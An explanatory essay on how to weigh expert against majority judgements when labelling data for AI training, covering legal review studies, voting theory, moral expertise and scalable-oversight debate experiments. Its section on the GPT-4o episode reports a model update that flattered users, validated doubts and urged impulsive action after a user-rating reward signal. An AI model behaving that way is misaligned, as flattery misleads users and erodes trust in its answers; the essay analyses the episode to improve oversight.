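The same kind of work looks very different without an authority. Barnett and Godjevac, in *Faster, better, cheaper legal document review, pipe dream or reality?*, describe a company that tried to choose between five review firms by giving them about 28,000 documents that its outside lawyers had also labelled. When the comparison proved inconclusive, the company brought in labels from a second law firm. It trusted neither law firm's labels enough to use them as a standard, and it never found out which review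 firm was best. All seven teams agreed on only 43% of the documents (counting an email and its attachments as one), and the share they marked as relevant ranged from 23% to 54%. The teams must have applied different standards of relevance, because occasional slips around a common standard wouldn't make one team mark more than twice as many documents as another.

Grossman and Cormack later reached a different view after working on a real Irish lawsuit. In *Factors Affecting the Performance of Reviewers in a Large-Scale Technology-Assisted Review Project*, Harbison, Grossman and colleagues studied experienced barristers who worked in pairs, with both members given the same briefing. Agreement within pairs ranged from 56% to 97%. On one category of documents, one pair agreed 89% of the time and a later pair 56%. When some of the barristers rated relevance on four levels instead of two, their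 disagreements were often large. In one category, their ratings were at least two levels apart on a fifth of the documents.

Solicitors who knew the case well checked some of the shared documents, and they disagreed with the barristers about as often as the barristers disagreed with each other. In one category, the two barristers agreed with the solicitors on 72% and 69% of documents, and with each other on 74%. If the solicitors had always been right and the barristers' mistakes had been unrelated, the barristers would have agreed with each other on only 58%. Either the barristers shared a reading that the solicitors didn't, or the solicitors also made mistakes.

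Harbison and colleagues doubt that any gold standard of relevance is possible. They report that some reviewers with unusual results had lost track of the criterion, while others weren't strictly wrong but had come to understand relevance differently. The 2012 study could classify most disagreement as error because a Topic Authority made the final decision. The solicitors in Dublin didn't have that authority, so their labels were opinions like the other reviewers' and couldn't serve as the standard.

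### Core and penumbra

In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished a general rule's core of settled meaning from the penumbra of doubtful cases around it. A rule against vehicles in a park clearly applies to a car but may or may not apply to a bicycle. If two lawyers disagree about the core, at least one of them is mistaken. In the penumbra, two competent lawyers can disagree without either being wrong, and a judge who decides the case is partly making the rule.

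*Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail* (Floro, Dhorasoo et al., 2026) used this idea to interpret disputes about French court decisions. Courts sometimes apply an article of the Civil Code without citing it, for example by saying that clear contract terms need no interpretation. Two legally trained experts read 1,015 passages, each paired with an article, and decided whether the court had applied the article in this way. They agreed on 66.6% of the pairs (kappa 0.33). These were hard cases, because an AI model had already judged that the article applied in every one. The same experts agreed on 98 of 100 pairs that the model had rejected.

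A third expert settled the 339 disputed pairs and answered no to 92.6% of them. The strict one of the first two experts had said yes to 50% of all pairs and the lenient one to 67%, so the third was stricter than either. The published totals imply that the third expert rejected 240 of the 256 pairs that only the lenient expert had accepted, and 74 of the 83 that only the strict one had accepted. Floro and colleagues report that the third expert sided with the strict one in 73.5% of disputes, but someone who always answered no would have done so in 75.5%.

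The final labels therefore depend heavily on one person's threshold. With this adjudicator, 450 of the 1,015 pairs count as implicit citations, but the total could have been anywhere from 425 to 764 depending on who settled the disputes.

The disputed pairs may fall in what Hart called the penumbra, the borderline cases where it is unclear whether a rule applies. According to the third expert, 43.4% of them involved passages that only stated facts or repeated a party's claims. Floro and colleagues think this fits Hart's account, because a court has to go through the facts of a borderline case in detail to decide whether the rule applies, so its decision can read like a finding of fact. They say their data are consistent with genuine ambiguity but don't prove it.

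At least one of their examples looks more like a question of knowledge, which a specialist in consumer law could probably have settled. A court had dismissed a copy of a credit offer as only "a beginning of proof in writing", a phrase from article 1361 of the Civil Code. One expert concluded that the court was applying that article. The strict expert disagreed because consumer credit has its own code with its own rules of proof, and the third expert agreed with the strict one.

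Floro and colleagues also found that AI models made more false positives on pairs the experts disputed (14.3%) than on pairs they agreed on (8.4%). This difference doesn't identify the cause either, since a model can err as easily on a difficult question with a right answer as on an ambiguous one.

### What each design can separate

| Study | Second judgement by the same person | Who set the standard | What remains mixed together |
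|---|---|---|---|
| Borgohain and Mariathas | None | Written criteria | Personal standards, knowledge and slips |
| Jafari and colleagues | None | A rubric and a practice session | Values and beliefs about patients |
| El Sheikh and colleagues | After discussion | An official definition | Learning, conformity and slips |
| Krause and colleagues | After discussion | The specialists, as they went along | Corrected mistakes and new conventions |
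| Grossman and Cormack | Ten documents, without discussion | One senior lawyer for each request | Slips, poor understanding and other reasonable readings |
| Floro and colleagues | None | The third expert | Strictness, legal knowledge and ambiguity |

It's unclear why specialists changed their grades after a meeting, just as it's unclear why raters withdrew labels in *VariErr NLI*. Krause and colleagues could have identified the slips by having each specialist regrade some of the disputed photographs before the meeting. If a specialist then noticed a microaneurysm they had missed, the first grade was a slip, and correcting it didn't require discussion.

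The two studies that depend on a single adjudicator would benefit most from adding a second. If two senior lawyers independently wrote guidelines for the same request, the documents on which their guidelines conflicted would show how much of the standard was a choice. Reviewers who broke a rule found in both sets would have made a mistake by either lawyer's standard.

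## When should an expert outweigh the majority?

When a question has a correct answer, an expert should outweigh the majority if the expert is much more accurate than the other raters and those raters are few or tend to make the same mistakes. On a question of value, knowing more about medicine or law doesn't entitle a rater to more weight. Many hard comparisons involve both kinds of question, and experts can let their own values influence their factual judgments without noticing.

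### How many votes an expert is worth

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet worked out how accurate a majority is. Suppose an odd number of raters, N, choose between two answers, and exactly one answer is correct. Each rater is right with probability p, and their mistakes are independent. As Shapley and Grofman (1984) state the result in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, the majority is right with probability

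$$P_N = \sum_{h=m}^{N} \binom{N}{h}\, p^h (1-p)^{N-h}, \qquad m = \frac{N+1}{2}$$

By Condorcet's jury theorem, the majority's accuracy rises towards 100% as the number of raters grows if each rater's probability of being correct is above one half, and falls towards zero if that probability is below one half.

| Raters | Majority's accuracy if each is right 60% of the time | If each is right 40% of the time |
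|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 5 | 68% | 32% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 21 | 83% | 17% |
| 39 | 89.8% | 10.2% |
| 41 | 90.3% | 9.7% |

It takes 41 raters who are each right 60% of the time to match one expert who is right 90% of the time. If the raters are right only 55% of the time, it takes about 160.

When raters differ in accuracy, a developer can do better than a simple majority. If mistakes are independent and both answers are equally likely at the outset, the most accurate rule gives each vote the weight

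$$w_i = \ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

and picks the answer with the larger total. Nitzan and Paroush published this rule in 1982, and Shapley had proved it in 1979. It comes from multiplying odds. The expert is nine times as likely to choose A if A is correct as if B is, because 0.9/0.1 = 9. For a rater who is right 60% of the time, the ratio is 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. Independent pieces of evidence multiply, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum.

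The expert's weight is ln 9, or 2.20, and each lay rater's is ln 1.5, or 0.41, so the expert's vote counts as much as about 5.4 lay votes. Suppose the expert chooses A and five lay raters all choose B. The odds in favour of A are 9/1.5⁵, or about 1.19 to 1, so A has a 54% chance of being correct. If a sixth lay rater also chooses B, A's chance drops to 44%, and the developer should go with the lay raters.

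Six lay raters can outweigh an expert if they all disagree with the expert. But six raters seldom all agree, so it takes a majority vote of 41 lay raters to match one expert's accuracy. The strength of the evidence against the expert depends on the margin of the vote. If 41 lay raters split 23 to 18 against the expert, their margin is only five votes, and the expert is still more likely to be right.

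Giving the expert an equal vote can lower accuracy. If an expert and six lay raters vote as equals, the majority is right 79% of the time, compared with 90% for the expert alone. With log-odds weights the panel is right 90.1% of the time, so the six lay raters add almost nothing. A second expert adds much more. Shapley and Grofman consider a group of two people with 90% accuracy and three with 60%. A simple majority of the five is right 87.7% of the time, and the weighted vote 92.7%. The weighted rule follows the two experts when they agree and lets the other three decide when they don't.

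Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Majority Voting* that these weights invert the logistic function in the Bradley-Terry model. They also extend the rule to questions with K possible answers, with weight ln((K − 1)p/(1 − p)). On a question with four answers, even a rater who is right 40% of the time gets a positive weight. If all raters are equally accurate, their weights are equal and a simple majority is the best rule.

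### When extra raters make the answer worse

On some questions, most people are wrong. If lay raters are right only 40% of the time on a type of item, the majority vote of 41 lay raters will be right less than 10% of the time. Lay votes on these items have a negative log-odds weight, so when raters choose between A and B, a unanimous lay vote for B is evidence for A.

In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026), university students judged whether white blood cells in images were cancerous. When only 10% of the cells were cancerous, individual students missed 51.1% of the cancerous ones, and the majority vote of seven students missed even more. When 25% or more were cancerous, larger groups missed fewer. People who rarely see a positive case tend to answer "no", and because they all acquire this habit, adding more of them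 strengthens the bias in the majority vote.

Raters of chatbot responses may have the same problem. Most responses about medicines contain nothing dangerous, so a rater who has read a hundred harmless ones may skim past a sentence that could put someone in hospital.

A developer usually knows only the raters' average accuracy, which can hide such cases. Suppose lay raters are right 70% of the time on four fifths of the questions, but only 20% of the time on the remaining fifth, which are misleading. Their average is 60%, as before. As the crowd grows, its majority becomes almost certain to be right on the first group and wrong on the second, so its accuracy approaches 80%. No crowd of these raters can match the expert. *Jury Theorems* (2021), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the general result that a very large group is right about as often as the shared evidence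 points to the right answer.

### When raters share their mistakes

Raters can make correlated mistakes without ever talking to each other. As *Jury Theorems* explains, secret voting stops people from copying one another, but they may still have read the same misleading article or learned the same outdated rule. A standard formula from survey research estimates how many independent raters a group of k is worth, where ρ is the average correlation between two raters' errors:

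$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

Suppose nine lay raters who are each right 60% of the time all disagree with a pharmacist who is right 90% of the time. If their errors are independent, their combined weight is 9 × 0.41, or 3.6, and they outweigh the pharmacist's 2.2. If ρ is 0.2, the nine are worth about 3.5 raters, with a combined weight of 1.4, and the pharmacist prevails. At that correlation a crowd of any size is worth at most 1/0.2, or five raters, which is less than the 5.4 votes the pharmacist is worth. (The formula describes the variance of an average, so this is only a rough guide to how far to trust a unanimous vote.)

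In *Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020) had 309 people predict races in the 2018 American midterm elections, with about 70 predictions per race. Individual predictions were right 60.8% of the time. The majority was right in 79% of races, but it would have been right in about 97% if the errors had been independent and the races equally hard.

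The correlation is even higher among AI models that judge other models' outputs. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven developers on whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges would have been right 99.99% of the time. The best single model did about as well as the panel or better. Kohli counted an answer as wrong if most of 100 human raters disagreed with it, and chose many items that divided people, so some of the shared "errors" may be readings that a minority of people also hold. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar loss on preference comparisons, where ten AI judges were equivalent to 3.5 independent ones.

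Experts share mistakes too, especially if they trained together or follow the same guideline. Shapley and Grofman suggest sorting people into blocs whose members tend to err together and giving each bloc a single weight based on its accuracy. Three pharmacists who rely on the same reference book would then count for little more than one.

### Answers that are more popular than people expect

If most raters are wrong, the developer needs some way to find the minority who are right. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) show in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* that raters' confidence may not identify that minority. They asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most said yes, because Philadelphia is large and famous, but the capital is Harrisburg. Those who answered no were about as confident as those who answered yes, so weighting the votes by confidence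 didn't change the result. Prelec and colleagues also prove that, even among perfectly rational people, two questions with opposite correct answers can produce identical votes and confidence levels.

Their solution is to ask each person to answer the question and predict how others will answer. The method picks the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that receives more votes than people predicted. People who know the capital is Harrisburg also know that many others don't, so they expect to be outvoted, while people who think it is Philadelphia expect nearly everyone to agree.

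Suppose 60% of raters think a medicine is safe to stop overnight, and on average they expect 90% of raters to agree. The other 40% know that stopping is dangerous, and they expect 70% to call it safe. The average prediction for "safe" is

$$0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.7 = 0.82$$

"Safe" gets 60% of the votes when people expected 82%, and "dangerous" gets 40% when they expected 18%. The method picks "dangerous" because it got more votes than expected, and the developer doesn't need to know who the experts are.

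Across 490 questions, the method made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. It did best on state capitals, with 48% fewer errors, and less well on general knowledge, with 14% fewer. It can also help when everyone is a specialist. Prelec and colleagues asked art professionals to estimate the prices of paintings. For a work priced at $100,000, a typical professional had a 30% chance of putting it above $30,000, but a majority of the professionals did so only 10% of the time. Each of them knew that expensive works are rare and leaned towards a low price, so the vote counted the same knowledge repeatedly.

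The method's guarantee assumes that people reason well from shared background knowledge. A false belief can also be surprisingly popular. If 20% of raters believe a rumour that a medicine contains poison, and raters on average expect only 10% to believe it, the method will pick the rumour.

Results for forecasts are also less impressive. In Rutchick and colleagues' study, the method got 51.4% of American football games right, while the majority got 53.9%. Among people who had scored in the top fifth on a football quiz, the method got 60.2% right and the majority got 59.0%, a difference of two or three games out of 216. Ai and colleagues prove that under their assumptions the method is no better than a majority vote for combining AI models' answers. They suggest that models share fewer systematic biases than human crowds do, but this is hard to reconcile with the correlations Kohli measured.

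A question of value has no correct answer for the method to find. Suppose the 60% think a chatbot should send patients back to their doctors, the 40% think patients should decide for themselves, and their predictions are the same as before. The method would pick the minority's view, but this would show only that the minority is larger than people thought.

### How a non-expert can recognise an expert

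All of these weights depend on knowing how accurate people are. A developer who doesn't know pharmacology has to judge pharmacists from the outside. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a novice can use when experts disagree:

- the arguments each expert gives, and how well each answers the other's objections;
- how many other experts agree with each of them;
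- what independent judges, such as universities and licensing bodies, think of them;
- whether either has an interest or bias that would explain their view;
- how often each has been right before.

Arguments are useful but risky evidence because a novice may mistake fluency for knowledge. Readers of legal advice may have done this when they preferred ChatGPT's advice. Goldman's point about the number of supporters is consistent with the formula for correlated errors. If a guru's followers believe whatever the guru believes, a thousand of them provide no more evidence than the guru alone.

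*Towards Group Learning* (2022) describes a model in which independent judges estimate each expert's competence and the group converts these estimates into log-odds weights. Somebody still has to decide whose estimates to trust.

Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence available to a novice. A person who can't follow an astronomer's calculations can still check whether a predicted eclipse happens. For raters, the closest equivalent is a set of reference items.

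A short test can badly misjudge a rater. Someone who gets nine of ten items right receives a weight of 2.2, and someone who gets eight right receives 1.4, so one more mistake reduces the rater's vote from the equivalent of 5.4 lay votes to 3.4. If a developer gives ten items to 100 people who are each right 60% of the time, about five will get nine or ten right by luck. With twenty items and the same 90% bar, fewer than one in 250 would pass.

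The mix of items also matters. In a set where 10% of the cells are cancerous, a rater who always answers "not cancerous" scores 90% and misses every cancer. The developer should therefore measure accuracy on dangerous items separately. On a medical labelling platform, cancerous cells made up 20% of the images that needed labels. Epping and colleagues found that raising their share among the reference items from 20% to 50% reduced the number that raters missed.

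Self-assessment is some evidence of expertise, but weaker evidence than a test. In the election study, people who called themselves extremely knowledgeable were right 68.2% of the time, compared with 60.8% for everyone. But the majority prediction of these self-declared experts was right slightly less often than that of the whole sample (77.3% against 79.1%). There were only 32 of them, which left about seven predictions per race instead of 70, too few for their errors to cancel out.

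If no reference items exist, people's predictions of each other's answers can help identify experts. McCoy and Prelec (2017), in *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions*, used these predictions to estimate the expertise of 220 people without an answer key. The estimates correlated at 0.79 with the people's actual accuracy. Cultural consensus theory, which uses only the answers, did nearly as well, at 0.74. These results are encouraging for factual questions, but neither method would measure expertise on a question of value.

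### Who gets more votes on a question of value?

One argument for equal votes is that the log-odds rule needs a number for p, and a question of value may have no correct answer. *Jury Theorems* notes that the rule doesn't require universal moral truths, and that a standard a society has settled on would be enough. But someone would still have to measure how accurately each rater applies that standard, and a disputed value has no uncontested reference items.

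Shapley and Grofman suggest that, even without a correct answer, accuracy can be defined by treating whatever the majority of an infinitely large population would choose as correct. This definition suits raters who stand in for the public, but it makes the most typical rater the most competent, so a professor of ethics with unusual views would get less weight than the average person.

Fairness is another reason for equal votes, because anyone voting on how a chatbot should treat people is partly voting on how they should be treated themselves. In *One person, one weight*, Baharad, Nitzan and Segal-Halevi (2022) say the main worry about weighting votes by skill is that a competent minority may gain excessive power. The philosopher David Estlund accepts that some people may be wiser than others about politics. But he argues, as *Jury Theorems* summarises it, that nobody can establish who they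 are beyond reasonable doubt, so the people left out could rightly object to being ruled by them.

Peter Singer argues in *Moral Experts* (1972) that it would be surprising if moral philosophers were no better than other people at reaching sound moral conclusions. They have practice in spotting bad arguments, they understand moral concepts and theories, and they can spend their working lives thinking about moral questions. His argument does seem to apply to some rating work. For example, a rater may want the chatbot to defer to the patient in one case and to the doctor in another, but be unable to name any relevant difference between the cases. An ethicist might notice the conflict and help the rater resolve it, which doesn't require giving the ethicist a second vote.

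Some philosophers doubt that we should defer to moral experts even if they exist. Sarah McGrath, in *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011), focuses on the problem of checking their judgements. We can compare a weather forecaster's predictions with the weather, but we have no comparable independent test of whether someone's moral judgements are correct. Usually we can only compare those judgements with our own, which favours people who already agree with us.

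In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), Alison Hills describes Eleanor, who believes that eating meat is wrong only because a reliable friend told her so. Eleanor may be right, but she doesn't understand why, so she would struggle to justify the belief or apply it to a new case. Hills's argument is about how a person should form moral beliefs. A company choosing training labels is in a different position, because what matters most is how the model treats its users. But part of her objection to relying on moral testimony still applies, because a reward model trained only on an expert's verdicts gets no reasons either, and it has to extend those verdicts to cases the expert never saw.

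Schwitzgebel and Cushman also tested whether philosophers' moral judgements are more consistent than those of other academics in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015). They gave both groups the same dilemmas in different orders and wordings. One was the trolley problem, which asks whether it is acceptable to kill one person to save several. The order and wording swayed the philosophers as much as the others. Philosophers who reported expertise on these issues did no better, and neither did people who had to pause and think before answering.

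In *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2022), Horvath and Wiegmann tested expert ethicists and lay people for five known biases. The ethicists showed some of them, but in some cases did slightly better than the lay people. This gives little reason to weight an ethicist's quick verdict on a preference comparison five times as heavily as anyone else's. It is less relevant to the conclusions ethicists reach after months of work. Even perfectly consistent ethicists could be wrong, because they could be applying a bad principle.

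### Splitting a mixed question

Whether a chatbot should tell patients they may stop a medicine today depends on what happens to patients who stop and how much each outcome matters. An expert has special knowledge only about what happens to those patients. Gilboa and colleagues' theorem gives this division a formal basis by allowing one set of weights for beliefs and another for values.

Suppose pharmacists estimate that, of every 100 patients who stop the drug overnight, 30 will escape an unpleasant side effect and 2 will end up in hospital, or 15 patients helped for each one harmed. The developer then asks ten raters how many patients would have to escape the side effect to justify one hospital stay. Six answer 20 and four answer 10, so the majority view is that the chatbot should not offer stopping today as an option. If better data showed that only 1 patient in 100 ends up in hospital,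 the ratio would be 30 to 1, and all ten raters would accept the risk. A change in the pharmacists' estimates can therefore reverse the outcome without their values counting for more than anyone else's.

In the 1970s, the Denver police wanted a new type of bullet, and community groups objected that it would cause worse injuries. *Science, Values, and Human Judgment* (Hammond and Adelman, 1976) describes how the city settled the dispute. Ballistics experts rated the available bullets on how well they would stop a person, how badly they would injure, and how much they would endanger bystanders. City officials and others, not the experts, decided how much each of the three should count. The combined scores pointed to a bullet that both sides accepted.

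Splitting a question can produce a contradiction, however. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, show that majorities on linked questions may be inconsistent even if every individual is consistent. Applied to the medicine, their example looks like this:

| | Is stopping overnight dangerous? | If it is dangerous, should the chatbot leave it out? | Should the chatbot leave it out? |
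|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rater 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Rater 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A developer who asks only for an overall choice will conclude that the chatbot should mention stopping, but one who asks about the parts and combines the answers will conclude that it should not. *Jury Theorems* notes that the better procedure depends on which questions people answer well. Asking about the parts makes more sense when specialists know the facts and everyone has a say on the values, because the developer can then put each question to the right people.

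Even then, an expert's values may affect the answer to the factual question. To answer "Is it safe to stop?", a pharmacist has to decide how much risk counts as safe. Two pharmacists may both put the chance of a hospital stay at 2%, and one may call that safe while the other doesn't. If the developer records either answer as a fact, that pharmacist's attitude to risk will determine the advice every patient gets, much as a senior lawyer's rulings on relevance caused other lawyers' readings to be counted as errors.

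A developer can reduce this danger by asking experts for numbers instead of verdicts. If experts give the same numbers but recommend different things, the difference probably comes from their values. The developer can also ask separately for each expert's personal recommendation and count it as one vote.

An expert's outlook can still affect their numerical estimates, though. A hospital pharmacist sees patients who did badly after stopping a medication but seldom those who felt better, and so may overestimate the risk of stopping. Estimates from pharmacists in different kinds of practice would help correct for that.

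### The GPT-4o sycophancy episode

In April 2025, OpenAI was about to release an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and had to choose between favourable user ratings and the doubts of its own testers. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what followed.

The update made several changes at once, including an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. OpenAI believes that, together, the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, or trying to please the user. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

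Before release, OpenAI's standard tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They didn't name sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy.

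OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users. The rollout finished on 25 April. By 27 April the company could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended, and the next day it began to restore the earlier version. It later wrote that the release was "the wrong call" and that it should have paid closer attention to the testers.

The GPT‑4o sycophancy episode can partly be read as a case of experts being right and the majority wrong. A user who shares a business plan and gets an enthusiastic reply can judge whether the reply is pleasant, but can't tell that the model would have been just as enthusiastic about the opposite plan. A tester who has dozens of conversations with the model is better placed to notice this, which would be a competence gap. Adding more users to the trial wouldn't have helped if they all enjoyed being agreed with. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*,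 its first statement on the episode, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

But the episode is weak evidence that testers should generally overrule users. OpenAI doesn't report how often its testers have had similar doubts about updates that turned out well. If they feel uneasy about most updates, their unease about this one was little evidence of a problem. Even a complete record would be short, because OpenAI had released only five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the previous year. We also only know about these doubts because the release went wrong.

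The testers' role mixes facts and values as well. OpenAI describes them as experienced designers who have absorbed its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. When they check a model against that document, they apply the company's standard, which explicitly discourages sycophancy. But OpenAI adds that their work involves "judgment and taste", and a tester who dislikes a warmer tone may have different taste from the users who like it. In its first statement, the company concedes that no single default personality can suit 500 million weekly users, and mentions plans to gather broader, more democratic feedback.

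OpenAI has since committed to blocking releases based on testers' concerns even when user ratings look good. That is sensible if testers fear that a model will encourage someone to act on a delusion, but harder to justify if they think it uses too many exclamation marks. In either case, the testers' doubts could have justified delaying the update for a few days to find out what lay behind them. OpenAI could have presented the model with opposite plans and checked whether it praised both, then shown the results to the users who had liked the update and asked whether they still did. If they had changed their minds, their ratings would have rested on a mistake about what the model was doing. If they hadn't, OpenAI would have faced a disagreement about values that the testers' expertise wouldn't have settled.

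### Conditions for deference

A developer should let an expert's answer override a majority's when all of the following are true:

- The disputed point has a correct answer, or the developer has separated the part that does from the part that depends on values.
- The expert has done better than the other raters on reference items or past cases of the same kind. There are enough of these to make luck an unlikely explanation, and they include the rare errors that do the most harm.
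- The expert's log-odds weight is larger than the combined weight of the majority's margin, after a discount for shared mistakes. If lay raters are usually wrong on such items, a larger majority doesn't strengthen their case.
- The expert has made a specific factual claim, such as the share of patients who will be harmed, that other experts can check.
- Other experts with different training, employers and values mostly agree. If they are divided, the developer should record the uncertainty instead of choosing a favourite.

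Raters who represent the public should have equal votes on the part that depends on values. If the developer sets the standard itself or appoints someone to do so, it should present that as its own choice, not as an expert finding. When experts have doubts but no track record, as may have been true of the GPT-4o testers, the developer should postpone the decision and test the specific thing that worries them.

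## Can help from AI bring non-experts up to expert judgement?

Help from AI can make non-experts more accurate on questions with correct answers, but in the experiments so far it has rarely brought them close to expert level. People tend to gain more from two AI systems arguing for opposite answers than from a single AI adviser, which can make them more confident without making them more accurate. If raters still disagree after good help, different values become a more likely explanation, but people can also keep disagreeing about plain facts.

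### The sandwiching design

Scalable oversight is the study of how people can supervise AI systems that are more capable than they are. Testing a supervision method requires knowing the right answers, which is difficult when the AI system outperforms everyone. In 2021, the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed sandwiching, which avoids this problem by using tasks on which the AI system is more capable than non-experts but experts can still check the results. Non-experts do the task alone and then with the system's help, and their answers are compared with the experts' answers.

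For questions with correct answers, the result is a direct measure of a competence gap:

$$\text{share of the gap closed} = \frac{\text{accuracy with help} - \text{accuracy alone}}{\text{expert accuracy} - \text{accuracy alone}}$$

Suppose lay raters answer 60% of factual questions about medicines correctly on their own and 80% with AI help, while pharmacists answer 90% correctly. The help has closed two thirds of the gap between lay raters and pharmacists.

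Preference comparisons are harder to interpret. Suppose lay raters and pharmacists choose different responses in 40 of 100 comparisons, but in only 15 after the lay raters get help from an AI system. Most of the 25 disagreements that disappeared probably came from missing knowledge, although some raters may have adopted the AI system's opinion about how to talk to patients. The 15 that remain may reflect different values, but it is also possible that the help left out an important fact, that the lay raters didn't trust the help, or that the pharmacists are wrong. Reference items can help rule out ignorance as the explanation, as they can for differences between demographic groups.

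### Early experiments

Bowman and colleagues tried the design in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) by having people answer difficult exam questions and questions about long passages while consulting a chatbot. These people did better than both the chatbot alone and people working without it.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the data and found a less encouraging explanation. On the exam questions, participants who had longer conversations with the chatbot were less likely to answer correctly. Many may have used their own answer when they knew it and accepted the chatbot's answer otherwise. Suppose a person knows 20% of the answers, and the chatbot is right 75% of the time on any question. Together they score 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.75, or 80%, even if the person evaluates none of the chatbot's arguments. Once the chatbot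 also knows everything the person knows, it scores the same 80% without the person's help.

Other researchers tested debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a judge, either a person or a weaker AI system, decides which answer is right. The proposal rests on the hope that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

The results of debate experiments depended on what the judge could see. Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that short debates did not help people answer hard questions about a text. Michael and colleagues (2023) hid the text from the judges but let the debaters quote from it, and judges were more accurate with debate than with a single adviser. Khan and colleagues (2024) used a similar design with AI debaters, and human judges reached 88% accuracy. They also found that a more capable single adviser made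 judges less accurate, because judges agreed with it more often whether or not it was right. Kenton and colleagues (2024) used AI judges on a wider range of tasks. When nothing was hidden from the judge, debate was not consistently better than having the judge answer directly.

Hiding a text from raters creates a competence gap that one accurate quotation can close, but a lay rater who doesn't know pharmacology may not understand the evidence even after seeing it.

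### Debate against a single adviser

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues tested debate on specialised subjects without hiding any information. Their 507 participants judged pairs of statements about ten scientific and technological developments, such as nuclear fusion and black hole imaging. For one pair, participants judged whether the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or had only funded exploratory research and given up.

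Each participant chose a statement and rated their confidence. They then either read a three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 or questioned a single copy that argued for one of the statements, which was false half the time. Finally, they chose again. Participants in a third group read a debate and then answered a different question on the same general topic.

| | Debate | Single adviser | Debate, then a related question |
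|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 92 | 80 | 89 |
| Right before | 41.3% | 51.3% | 50.6% |
| Right after | 57.6% | 48.8% | 58.4% |
| Switched from wrong to right | 19 | 16 | – |
| Switched from right to wrong | 4 | 18 | – |

The debate group's gain was statistically significant (p = 0.028), but the group started well below the others and below the 50% expected from guessing. The low start was probably bad luck, so part of the gain may be a return to normal. The estimate is fairer if it includes two more groups, of 127 and 105 people, who read debates in the same way before discussing them with others. Across all 324 people, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%, a gain of about ten points instead of sixteen.

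The best evidence that debate helped is that people who started with a wrong answer were more likely to change it. Among the 92 people in the debate group, 35% of those who started out wrong switched, compared with 11% of those who started out right. A single adviser changed people's minds about equally often whether they had been wrong (41%) or right (44%), and raised their average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100.

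Carro and colleagues also suggest that the benefit carries over to related questions, but their data don't establish this. The third group's final score of 58.4% has a 95% confidence interval of 49% to 67%, which includes the score expected from guessing. They point out that this group finished level with the debate group, but the uncertainty in that comparison runs from 13 points worse to 15 points better.

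No experts took part in the study or checked the statements, which the researchers wrote from published sources. We therefore can't calculate how much debate narrowed the gap between non-experts and experts. If experts would have scored 95%, for example, a rise from 48.5% to 58.6% closes about a fifth of the gap.

### People with opposed beliefs about COVID-19

The participants in that study had little reason to care whether supersonic airliners existed. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) chose COVID-19, a subject on which people had already taken sides. From 650 candidates, they selected 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. The participants judged whether claims about the disease were true, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones. Experts had already checked the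 claims against journal articles.

Each participant judged several claims, some after a debate between two copies of GPT-4o and others after talking to a single copy. The single copy argued for the true answer about half the time.

| | Before debate | After debate | Before single adviser | After single adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 56.0% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

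Debate improved both groups' accuracy by about seven points. We would expect this if the two sides differed partly in their beliefs and were willing to revise them. It also suggests that mixed evidence doesn't always make opposing sides more entrenched, although it did for supporters and opponents of the death penalty in a 1979 study.

A lot of disagreement must have remained, though. If each group's mistakes were spread evenly over the claims, a mainstream participant and a sceptic would have disagreed on about 47% of claims before the debates and 42% afterwards. The claims all have documented answers, so the remaining disagreement was about facts.

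The experiment can't show the opposite case, a value disagreement that survives after both sides accept the facts, because Rahman and colleagues asked only about facts. They could have added a question about policy. Two people may both come to accept that surgical masks work better than cloth ones but still disagree about whether governments should require them in a pandemic. If debates brought people's factual answers together but not their policy answers, that would be much better evidence of a difference in values.

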